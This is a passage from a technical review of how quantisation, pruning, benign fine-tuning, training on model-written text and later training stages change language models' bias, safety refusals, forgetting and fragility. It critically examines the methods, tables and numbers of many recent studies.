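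The changes went in both directions about equally often, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about whether quantisation makes models more biased. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) lists some studies that found less bias after quantisation and others that found more.

Bias can change for one social group even when the average stays stable. Across all the quantised models, the share of biased BBQ answers fell by 1.1% for questions about short people and rose by 1.6% for questions about men. In the quantised versions of Qwen2.5-14B, it fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. When researchers compare many groups, some will show large changes by chance, so these two changes need confirmation on new questions. But a developer whose model makes decisions about people would still want to see results for each group.

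### Stereotypes after pruning

Pruning can increase stereotyping even when perplexity barely moves. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, asked three models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each, before and after pruning. These are the results for Wanda, with half and then 70% of the weights removed:

| Model | Perplexity (intact → 50% → 70%) | Stereotyped answers, % (intact → 50% → 70%) |
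|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 → 4.52 → 7.12 | 28.2 → 51.9 → 40.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 → 13.10 → 67.71 | 6.5 → 6.5 → 33.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 → 5.66 → 19.40 | 14.9 → 14.4 → 38.1 |

Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, but the model chose the stereotyped answer 84% more often, bringing the rate to 51.9%. Random guessing among the three options would select that answer a third of the time, so the pruned model favors stereotypes.

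At the same level of pruning, perplexity rose much more in the other two models, by 47% and 28%, but their stereotyping did not increase. The paper emphasises the Mistral result, which is only one of three. Still, the table shows that stereotyping can increase when perplexity rises less and fail to increase when it rises more.

At 70%, the models seem to have lost most of their ability to comprehend the questions. Gemma chose the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, about what random guessing would produce. The other two models still somewhat favored stereotyped answers.

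This affects how to read another of the paper's main findings. Rath and Maliakkal found that after 70% pruning, the models chose the stereotype at least once on 47 to 59% of the questions where the intact model had never chosen it in five runs. They compare this with the 21% of flips that Hua and colleagues found after quantisation, and conclude that pruning is far more dangerous.

But a model that guessed independently in each run would choose the stereotype at least once in five runs on 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, of the questions. If it repeated the same guess in every run, the figure would be 33%. The observed 47 to 59% lies between the two, so guessing could account for most of it. The comparison with quantisation is also unfair because a question counts here if even one answer in five runs changes.

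### Stereotypes in open answers

A model that avoids stereotypes in multiple-choice questions may still use them in its own writing. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested this with requests for everyday advice in eight languages. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), which also argues for certifying the exact build that users receive, gives some examples. In one, a landlord mentions that some tenants, including students and middle-aged people, are late with their rent. The request doesn't call for a generalisation about either group, but a model may make one.

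The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, with its reasoning switched off. The last two columns show how often two AI judges found a stereotype in the open answers. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Correct on ambiguous BBQ questions | Stereotypes, by Claude Sonnet 5 | Stereotypes, by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 98 | about 97 | 23.8 | 4.2 |
| 2-bit | 98 | about 97 | 26.7 | 5.3 |
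| 1-bit | 98 | about 97 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The short tests gave almost perfect scores, but one judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of the open answers, which the short tests alone would not have revealed. These figures do not show that compression caused the stereotypes, because they start at 4 bits and do not include the original model, which may have written nearly as many.

Whether stereotyping increases with further compression depends on which model judges the answers. The rate nearly doubled between 4 bits and 1 bit when Qwen3-8B was the judge, but hardly changed when Claude Sonnet 5 was. Claude's ratings are probably more reliable. In a smaller comparison, they matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 85% of the answers, while Qwen3-8B's ratings were uncorrelated with those of either model. Ferrara therefore calls the increase provisional.

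Qwen3-8B also wrongly marked some answers as stereotyped. It had marked 48 of the 1-bit model's answers this way, and another judge rated them from 0 (no biased content) to 4 (a biased generalisation stated as fact). Ten scored 0, 33 scored 2 or more, and none scored 4.

Some separate evidence suggests an increase. In another test, which measured how often the models continued a text in a biased way, Claude's rate rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits, and Qwen3-8B's also rose. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports slightly more stereotyping in written answers, especially after heavy compression, though toxicity sometimes fell. But when Ferrara compared 8-bit and 2-bit versions of models from five families, no family showed a clear change under either judge. A small increase on some tests is plausible but not well established.

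Ferrara explains the difference between short and open tests with the same idea that explains other flips. Safety training directly rewards refusing an obviously harmful request, so refusal should have a large lead over compliance. Avoiding a stereotype in a piece of advice gets less direct training and may have a small lead. If rounding shifts the lead by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the chance that it overturns a lead of m is:

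P(change) = Φ(−m/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit doubles σ. If a small lead equals one σ before the bit is removed, the chance of a change rises from 16% to 31%. If a large lead equals four σ, it rises only from 0.003% to 2.3%.

This could explain why refusal survived in Qwen3.6-27B, and small models might lose more refusals because their leads are smaller. But if the explanation is right, stereotyping should also rise as precision falls, and Claude's ratings of the advice requests hardly rose. Ferrara did not measure the leads directly, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

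Letting a model reason before it answers may reduce stereotyping, but not in every model. By Qwen3-8B's ratings, reasoning roughly halved stereotyping in Qwen3.6-27B and made almost no difference in Gemma-4-31B. A developer would therefore have to test this on each model.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. The studies here concern such accidental changes, not the deliberate removal of safeguards. Whether fine-tuning weakens refusals, and by how much, depends heavily on how one measures safety.

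Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained LoRA adapters for four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used five harmless datasets, including school maths and science questions, and tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers to SORRY-Bench prompts than before, but more to BeaverTails-Intent prompts. Whether the training appeared to make the model safer therefore depended on which collection was used.

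Changing the grader can also reverse the result. Llama Guard 3 classifies whether an answer is harmful, while SORRY-Bench's grader checks whether the model complied with the request. An answer that explains the dangers of something without giving instructions may comply to some extent without being harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions, its harmful answers became less frequent between the first and last pass through the data, but its compliance rose.

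Some of the apparent changes in safety were losses of ability. After training on ARC, whose answers are single letters, the Qwen3 models often answered harmful prompts with single letters. A reply of "C" to a request for dangerous instructions gives no useful information, but Llama Guard rated many such replies as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% in Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% in Qwen3-8B.

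The grader in Xu and colleagues' experiments made the opposite mistake, rating gibberish as harmless. A damaged model can therefore appear either safer or more dangerous than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers with a separate model, because a very high value suggests that the answers may be incoherent.

Methods that are meant to keep a model safe during fine-tuning need a similar check. One of them, SafeLoRA, adjusts the adapter after training so that it interferes less with the model's safety training. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, in per cent:

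| Version | Correct maths answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate version | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8 | 3.2 |

The safest SafeLoRA version lost most of the accuracy the model had gained from fine-tuning, while the most accurate version kept nearly all of it and was almost as safe. Choosing a version only by its harmful answers would therefore give up most of that gain for little added safety. SafeLoRA did worse on a set of harder science questions, where it lowered the same model's accuracy by at least four points and its most accurate version gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA.

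### The language of training and testing

An English safety test may also miss changes in other languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 1,000 harmless examples, in English or in one of eight other languages. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests in English. Models fine-tuned in another language also received the requests in that language.

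After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, it generally complied less often after training in other languages, so an English test alone would have suggested an improvement.

Other models behaved differently. Llama-3.2-3B complied more often in English after training in any of the languages, but only about half of its versions complied more often in the language they were trained in. Gemma-3-1B's compliance often doubled in both tests, though not after training in Irish. The results therefore did not generalize from English to other languages or from one model to another.

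Some of the increases outside English may reflect better language skills. Before fine-tuning, the models usually complied less often in other languages than in English, perhaps because they understood or wrote those languages less well. Hawkins and colleagues machine-translated the answers back into English before grading them. They argue that translation errors rarely hide whether a model complied, which seems reasonable for detailed answers but less certain for brief or garbled ones.

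General ability tests did not predict the changes in safety. In Gemma-3-1B, compliance with harmful requests tended to rise with scores on a short version of MMLU, while in Llama-3.2-1B it rose as those scores fell. Qwen3-0.6B appeared to become safer in most languages when tested on harmful requests, but it also complied less often with harmless ones. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged the model.

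## What repeated training makes a model forget

Fine-tuning can remove a model's knowledge and skills as well as its refusals, and most released models go through several rounds of fine-tuning. Developers usually check each round by comparing average scores before and after. As with flips after compression, new right answers can cancel out lost ones in the average. The problem is worse after training because training is supposed to produce new right answers, so a large gain in maths can easily hide a loss in history.

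### Counting lost answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure losses and gains separately. They argue that facts are not interchangeable, since learning the name of one president does not make up for forgetting another. They define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, and backward transfer as the share that it answers wrongly before and correctly after.

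On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among k options. With four options, guessing produces three wrong answers for every lucky one, so the wrong answers show how many right ones were luck:

lucky answers = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

chance forgetting = lucky answers before × error rate after

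Suppose that a training stage raises a model's score on 1,000 four-option questions from 700 to 720. It loses 100 right answers and gains 120. Before training, the model had 300 wrong answers, which implies 100 lucky ones and 600 that it knew. Chance forgetting is 0.10 × 0.28, or 2.8%. Subtracting this from the observed 10% leaves 7.2%, or 72 questions, which is 12% of what the model knew. The same correction reduces the gains from 12% to 9.2%. (In the paper's own example, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and forgetting of 10% becomes "about 6%", but the formula gives 8%.)

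The correction probably removes too little, because it assumes that the 100 questions the model guessed correctly are no more likely than any others to be answered wrongly after training. If the model still doesn't know those answers, a fresh guess will be wrong 75% of the time, and guessing could explain 75 of the 100 losses instead of 28. But a model that repeats its old guesses would lose none of those questions by chance. Running the unchanged model twice would give a better estimate, especially here, because Harmon and colleagues sampled the answers at random.

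A model can also score lower on a test without having lost the knowledge being tested. In individual outputs, some coding models buried the answer to a general question in program code, and others replied with a number when the test required a letter. The grading program could miss such answers.

### Which stages and abilities lose most

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 public models with the versions they had been trained from, on 12 benchmarks. They mostly describe the changes in words rather than numbers:

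| Training stage | Examples | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate across abilities, higher in the maths models | Small |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, highest for culture and knowledge | Moderate, largest in maths |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and large for culture | Large in maths and logic |
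| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner | Low to moderate with mixed data, high with code alone | Moderate with mixed data, low with code alone |

Knowledge of culture declined most, while maths and logic improved most. A developer who tested only reasoning would therefore miss the losses. Part of the gain probably comes from better use of existing knowledge, because base models often need carefully written prompts to use what they have already learned.

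Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging a trained model's weights with those of its earlier version, which some developers do to recover lost abilities, did not reliably help. For two of the three models Harmon and colleagues tried, mixing in even a small share of the earlier weights made performance worse.

Overall, they found much less forgetting than earlier research had suggested. But they compared models that different companies had trained on different data, so the table cannot show whether the method, the data or the amount of training caused a loss.

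### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Controlled experiments are better for comparing methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers it is given, while reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes itself.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one of three tasks at a time and tested them on the other two, a maths test and two sets of safety prompts. The three tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers written by a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table shows the change on the new task and the average change on the other tests, in percentage points.

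| Model | Trained on | Supervised: new task / others | Reinforcement: new task / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

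Supervised fine-tuning caused larger losses in every row, though on IFEval it also taught the new task better. Smaller training steps reduced the forgetting, but the models learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data.

A model might seem to forget less under one training method only because it learned less. To rule this out, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B with different settings and compared those that performed equally well on a new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on six older tests almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most severely after maths training, where even small gains came with sharp losses on the older tests.

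Both studies measured forgetting as a fall in average accuracy. A model whose accuracy changed by 0.2 points after reinforcement learning could have lost many correct answers and gained nearly as many new ones. Counting the answers lost and gained in these experiments would show whether reinforcement learning preserves knowledge or partly replaces it.

### Why a model's own answers protect old skills

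Training data is "on-policy" when the model being trained has just written it. Using such data seems to explain most of the advantage of reinforcement learning. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly in a terse style 30% of the time, correctly in a wordy style 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers regardless of style would, in the ideal case, make the model terse 75% of the time and wordy 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as before. Supervised training on wordy answers pushes the wordy style towards 100%.

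Both versions now always answer correctly, but the supervised version differs more from the original. With the new model's probabilities as p in the earlier formula, KL divergence is 0.92 nats after reinforcement learning and 2.30 nats after supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the original model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a related argument using a simple classifier, which forgets even when trained on entirely correct examples because it also learns their style.

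Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They measured KL divergence on the new task only, so the test doesn't require a list of old skills. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. For the classifier, they could also calculate which correct labels would keep it closest to its original state. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the training answers matter more than the algorithm.

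Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise reports that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting in Qwen2.5-3B. In that study, supervised fine-tuning taught the model a science task faster but disrupted more of its internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular functions.

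Chen and colleagues found that training a model on correct answers it wrote before training began caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. This result is also puzzling, because in the example above those answers would have the same three-to-one ratio of styles, so the model should forget little. One possible reason is that the model trained repeatedly on a fixed sample and learned the sample's peculiarities as well as the correct answers.

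Generating new answers at the start of every pass through the data let the models match or exceed the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that fresh answers helped on a programming task. Its on-policy method learned more and forgot less than supervised training on successful answers collected from the version of the model that served as its teacher.

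Training on a model's own fresh answers can also help it retain earlier tasks when it learns several in sequence. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary sequential training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on earlier tasks by 13.9 points. Mixing in some of the model's own answers to those tasks reduced the loss to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.7 points with 10%. At 1%, the loss was 46% smaller than with ordinary replay, which reuses the original training examples.

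Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar patterns after supervised and reinforcement training, so they reported the two together. The results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues trained small models hard on one narrow task, while developers of public models often use broad mixtures of data that may preserve other skills. On a narrow task, supervised fine-tuning carries a higher risk of forgetting than reinforcement training, but it doesn't have to cause severe forgetting when the training data is broad.

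### How rare cases disappear from model-written text

On-policy training protects old skills partly because the model already has them in its weights and only has to keep them. A new model trained only on an older model's text cannot learn anything the text leaves out.

Suppose one text in a collection of 1,000 describes a rare disease. A model trained on the collection writes about the disease in 0.1% of its texts, and then generates 1,000 texts to train the next model. On average, one of them will describe the disease, but the probability that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and in that case the next model has no examples of it to learn from. If two do, the next model will write about the disease more often, but the number can still fall to zero in a later generation. After that, the disease cannot reappear in the texts unless somebody adds outside data.

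If every model copies the frequencies in its training texts exactly, these are the probabilities that a topic has disappeared:

| Share of the original texts | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1% | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

These figures are only an illustration, because real models generalise as well as copy. Many people generate text at a low "temperature" setting, which can speed up the loss by making likely words even likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, so if one option has a 1% chance and the only alternative has 99%, the first drops to about 0.01% in one step.

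Shumailov and colleagues made this effect widely known in 2024 as "model collapse". *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes it as happening in stages. At first, models produce fewer rare patterns while average performance appears stable. Later, their output becomes less varied and less accurate, and in extreme cases turns into nonsense.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models continued to write grammatical, confident text long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. This makes sense, because every text gives practice in grammar, but only a few mention any particular rare fact. A quick read of the output, or a perplexity test on ordinary prose, could therefore miss the problem. But in their own small fine-tuning experiment, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from model-written data.

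Counting how often a rare topic appears may not be enough either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image generators on a mix of real and generated images, after deliberately distorting some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated clothing images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had made other items pass for bags, while the real bags became less recognisable. The experiment did not involve text, but a language model might similarly keep mentioning a rare disease while its descriptions of the disease become wrong.

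### How much model-written text is too much

Most developers mix model-written text with human text instead of replacing the human text entirely. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0 to 50% model-written examples, which they did not filter for errors. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's maths accuracy was 24.1% with no model-written examples, 22.8% when they made up 20% of the data, 19.3% at 30% and 14.2% at 50%. Its reading comprehension score fell less, from 68.2 with no model-written examples to 60.3 at 50%. Du and colleagues conclude that using up to 20% model-written data is safe.

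The paper's results are too inconsistent to establish 20% as a threshold. The maths score after one round at 30% is 19.3% in one table and 23.8% in another. The formula for a safe share gives about 16% for the largest model, while the text gives about 27%. It is still plausible that more unfiltered model-written data causes more damage.

A single threshold for the share of model-written data is unlikely to suit every case, because the effect of a given share depends on whether the answers are checked. For example, if a program verifies every maths solution before training, the model will not learn from wrong final answers. But this check does not restore kinds of problems the model has stopped writing, so the training mixture can be accurate and still become narrower.

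### When keeping the real data helps

The main reply to worries about collapse is that developers can keep their original data. In the example above, if every generation trains on the original 1,000 texts plus 1,000 new ones, at least one text in 2,000 will always describe the disease. If developers instead keep every text from every generation, the text about the disease may be the only one in 11,000 after ten generations. Keeping the original data therefore prevents the topic from disappearing, but the topic can still become so rare that a model barely learns it.

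Ott proves a version of this for two simple mathematical models, linear regression and fitting a bell curve. Collapse occurs when each generation's data replaces the old data, unless the amount of data grows fast enough. Language models are far more complicated, so the proofs support the general principle but do not show how much data a developer needs to keep.

Adding fresh real data in each generation also helps, but a small sample may not include enough rare cases. Zhang and colleagues trained each generation of their clothing-image model on 128 images. They counted a run as a failure if, after six rounds, the typical rare images had fallen below half of their original share. In one setting with distorted images, the risk of failure fell below 20% at between 72 and 112 real images per round. So the risk could still be substantial when more than half of the training images were real. These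 data sets are too small for the numbers to be a good guide to language models, but the total share of real data matters less if the real examples seldom include the rare case.

Developers also need to know which of their data is human-written. This is easy for an archive saved years ago but harder for new web text, which mixes human and model-written pages without labels. Myakala and colleagues propose screening such collections for a narrow vocabulary, a lack of rare phrases, and text that is similarly predictable to several models. The method requires a sample of older human text for comparison, which is another reason to keep an archive.

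### Catching the loss early

Rare facts are a sensible place to look for early damage, but they need a separate test because a general score such as perplexity can hide their loss. The developer should choose a fixed list of facts before training and test them with written answers, because a model may still pick the right answer from four options after it has stopped producing that answer on its own.

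Output diversity requires a different test, in which the model answers the same open-ended prompts many times. If 200 invented biographies contained 60 occupations before training and 35 afterwards, the model's range has probably narrowed, even if every biography reads well. The sampling settings have to stay the same, and the prompts should allow many good answers, since less variety in answers to an arithmetic problem is no loss. Du and colleagues found that diversity and accuracy fell at the same time, so a drop in diversity may not always give early warning of a drop in accuracy.

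They recommend calibration error instead, which measures how far a model's confidence differs from its actual accuracy. In their maths experiment with 30% model-written data, calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.14 after one round, while accuracy barely moved, from 24.1% to 23.8%. But another of their tables gives 19.3% accuracy for the same condition. If that lower figure is right, accuracy had already dropped, and the rise in calibration error was not an early warning.

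Any proposed warning sign also needs a known rate of false alarms. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, tested warning signals on stock-market and film-recommendation data and required each to have a false-alarm rate of 3 to 7% in normal cases. None met the requirement. The closest signal on the film data had a rate of 1.4% and detected only 11% of collapses. Mullett did not run this test on language models, where the reliability of such signals is still largely unknown.

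Item-level forgetting is easier to interpret because a person can read and check each lost answer. Developers can save the original model's answers and compare them with the new ones after every training stage. Reading the lost answers would also show whether the model has forgotten the facts or only changed its answer format.

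## Further training as a stress test

Comparing a model's answers item by item before and after a training stage shows what the model lost in that stage, but not how the next stage will affect it. A stress test deliberately applies a further training stage and measures what the model retains. It can distinguish between models that score equally on every ordinary test.

### Equal scores that come apart

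Two well-known recipes for teaching a model to reason, s1 and LIMO, use a thousand worked solutions or fewer and repeat them 5 and 15 times, respectively. Tests run right after this training suggest that the repetition does no harm. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether it leaves the model's reasoning easily damaged by later training.

The starting point was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of the test problems when made to reason before answering. Sheikh trained it on its own correct solutions to other maths problems. These taught it nothing new, so any later difference between versions had to come from the way Sheikh presented the solutions. Each version received 140 updates (adjustments of the weights) with 32 solutions per update:

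- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model visited the drilled model's problems just as often, but almost always with a different correct solution.

Compared with the once-trained model, the drilled model saw more repeated texts and far fewer problems, and either difference could do damage. The fresh-solution model is a control for identifying the cause, since it saw as few problems as the drilled model but hardly any repeated texts.

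Sheikh then trained all three on material that did not teach maths problem-solving. The realistic stage was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions, at the same learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) as the reasoning training. Two harsher stages used only 20 updates but three times the learning rate. One used 640 of the same instructions, and the other used short puzzles with bare answers, which rewarded the model for answering without reasoning. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 221 problems from MATH-500, with four attempts at each.

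| Model | Before | One pass of instructions | Harsh stage, instructions | Harsh stage, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no reasoning training | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The drilled model scored highest before the later stages and by far the lowest after each of them. The fresh-solution model held up, so the damage came from repeating the same texts, not from having few problems. A drilled model saved after about three passes also held up, scoring 94.0% and 92.8% after the harsh stages, so in this model the fragility appeared between three and eight passes.

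Solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, are closer to what s1 and LIMO use. With these solutions, the drilled model fell from 95.0% to 33.7% after the harsh instruction stage and to 1.1% after the bare answers. Fresh solutions again prevented the loss.

The learning rate of the later stage mattered more than its length. The drilled model lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained model after sixty updates at the ordinary rate, and 36.2 points more after twenty updates at triple the rate, although the product of rate and updates was the same. A stress test described only as "fine-tuned on 2,000 instructions" is therefore missing the learning rate.

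### Suppressed or erased

A model can score lower after training because it no longer starts reasoning on its own or because it reasons worse. After the harsh instruction stage, none of the 9B models that Sheikh checked started reasoning on its own, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Both the drilled and once-trained models had therefore become much worse for anyone who simply typed in a question. They were only 9.7 points apart in this test, but the gap was 35.4 points when Sheikh started every response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, as in the table above. Without the marker, the test missed most of the difference in ability.

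Even with its reasoning opened, the drilled model often stopped early. Its median response after the bare-answer stage was 103 tokens, against 1,294 for the once-trained model. Sheikh added "Wait" whenever a response stopped early, which recovered 41% of the drilled model's extra loss after the instruction stage and 6.5% after the bare-answer stage. By a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, this counted as lost ability.

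A little more training overturned that reading. Sheikh gave the damaged models further correct solutions, to problems that none of the models had trained on, and tested them along the way:

| Drilled model after | 0 updates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh stage, instructions | 59.3 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| Harsh stage, bare answers | 22.5 | 51.0 | 79.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 |

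The amount recovered is easiest to judge against a model that never broke:

share recovered = (accuracy now − accuracy when damaged) / (control's accuracy − accuracy when damaged)

For the instruction stage, five updates on 160 solutions recovered (93.9 − 59.3) / (94.7 − 59.3), or 98%, of the lost accuracy. The model might have learned some mathematics from those solutions. To rule this out, Sheikh trained the damaged models on reasoned answers to general chat requests, which contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates brought them back to 94.0% and 92.3%. The later stage had suppressed the skill without erasing it, but a user who doesn't run the repair still gets wrong answers.

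Recovery may have taken so little training partly because of the method. Sheikh trained only LoRA adapters, and the frozen base model could solve 94.7% of the problems throughout. After full fine-tuning, recovery might take longer or fail.

### How far the result extends

The harsh instruction stage caused extra loss on all four sets of drilled problems, but the amount ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. A milder stage of 60 updates gave steadier results, from 13.1 to 17.8 points in three runs. One run of a harsh test can therefore show that a model is fragile, but it is a poor guide to how large the loss would be for a particular user.

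Sheikh registered 70 predictions before running the experiments. Fifty held, 17 failed at least in part, and three could not be judged. Twelve of the failures concerned a side project on arithmetic puzzles. The predictions behind the main comparison held, including those about the fresh-solution model. One failed prediction was that the model drilled on gpt-oss-120b's solutions would lose at least 10 extra points in the milder stage (it lost 6.9). The record supports the claim that repetition causes fragility much better than it supports any explanation of how.

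The result also may not apply to skills that are new to a model. Sheikh tested this with multiplication in base 7 under a tight token limit, where the base model solved only 0.2% of problems. Here repetition mainly reduced how much the model learned. The drilled model reached 37.9%, the fresh-solution model 58.1% and the once-trained model 66.3%. After the milder later stage, their scores fell by 11.3, 19.4 and 15.5 points respectively, so the drilled model did not lose more than the others. After the harsh stage, all three scored below 0.5%.

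High divergence from the original model is a good reason to run the stress test but cannot replace it. Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to KL divergence from the original model, and the drilled model stood out on a similar measure. It gave the tokens in the base model's own solutions about 10% less probability on average, while the once-trained model barely differed from the base. But Sheikh also trained a model on solutions sampled at a low temperature, without repeating them. That model reached three-quarters of the drilled model's divergence, yet had less than two points of extra loss in both harsh stages. In the arithmetic project, a model with a very small divergence still lost 27 points.

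In the milder stage, replay reduced the drilled model's extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1 when its original solutions made up 6.25% of each batch. A developer can do this easily, but a company that downloads the finished model usually can't because it doesn't have the original training data.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive

Fragility can also build up during pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used published copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points during pretraining. The copies kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. It also did about 2% worse on several standard tests, which put it level with a copy from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer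 and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining".

The name overstates the evidence from OLMo. The differences are a few per cent and come from a single pretraining run, and a 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. The saved copies also came from different points in a schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens.

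To remove this second difference, the researchers pretrained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million weights and 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then applied the same change to each model and measured:

sensitivity = perplexity after the change − perplexity before it

Researchers changed pretrained models either by adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights or by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. They then measured perplexity on general web text like the pretraining data, so a rise indicates damage to what the model learned in pretraining. This rise grew steadily with the length of pretraining. At first, longer pretraining still gave a better model after the change, because the original model improved faster than the rise grew. With large enough changes, further pretraining eventually gave a worse model after the change.

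Springer and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength s removes an error of s². But once the feature is in the weights, noise can distort it, which adds an expected error of c × s, where c grows with the amount of noise and the size of the network. The feature is worth learning only if s is larger than c. Take features of strength 2, 1 and 0.4, with c at 0.5. (The errors with noise leave out a constant that is the same in every row.)

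| Features learned | Error without noise | Expected error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| Strongest only | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| Strongest two | 0.16 | 1.66 |
| All three | 0 | 1.70 |

The third feature makes the undisturbed model perfect and the disturbed one slightly worse. More noise raises c, so the turning point comes earlier, as it did in the experiments. A language model doesn't learn a list of independent features, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict when a real model will reach the turning point.

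Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate reduces the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, general perplexity eventually worsened on four of the six tasks tested with a 30-million-weight model.

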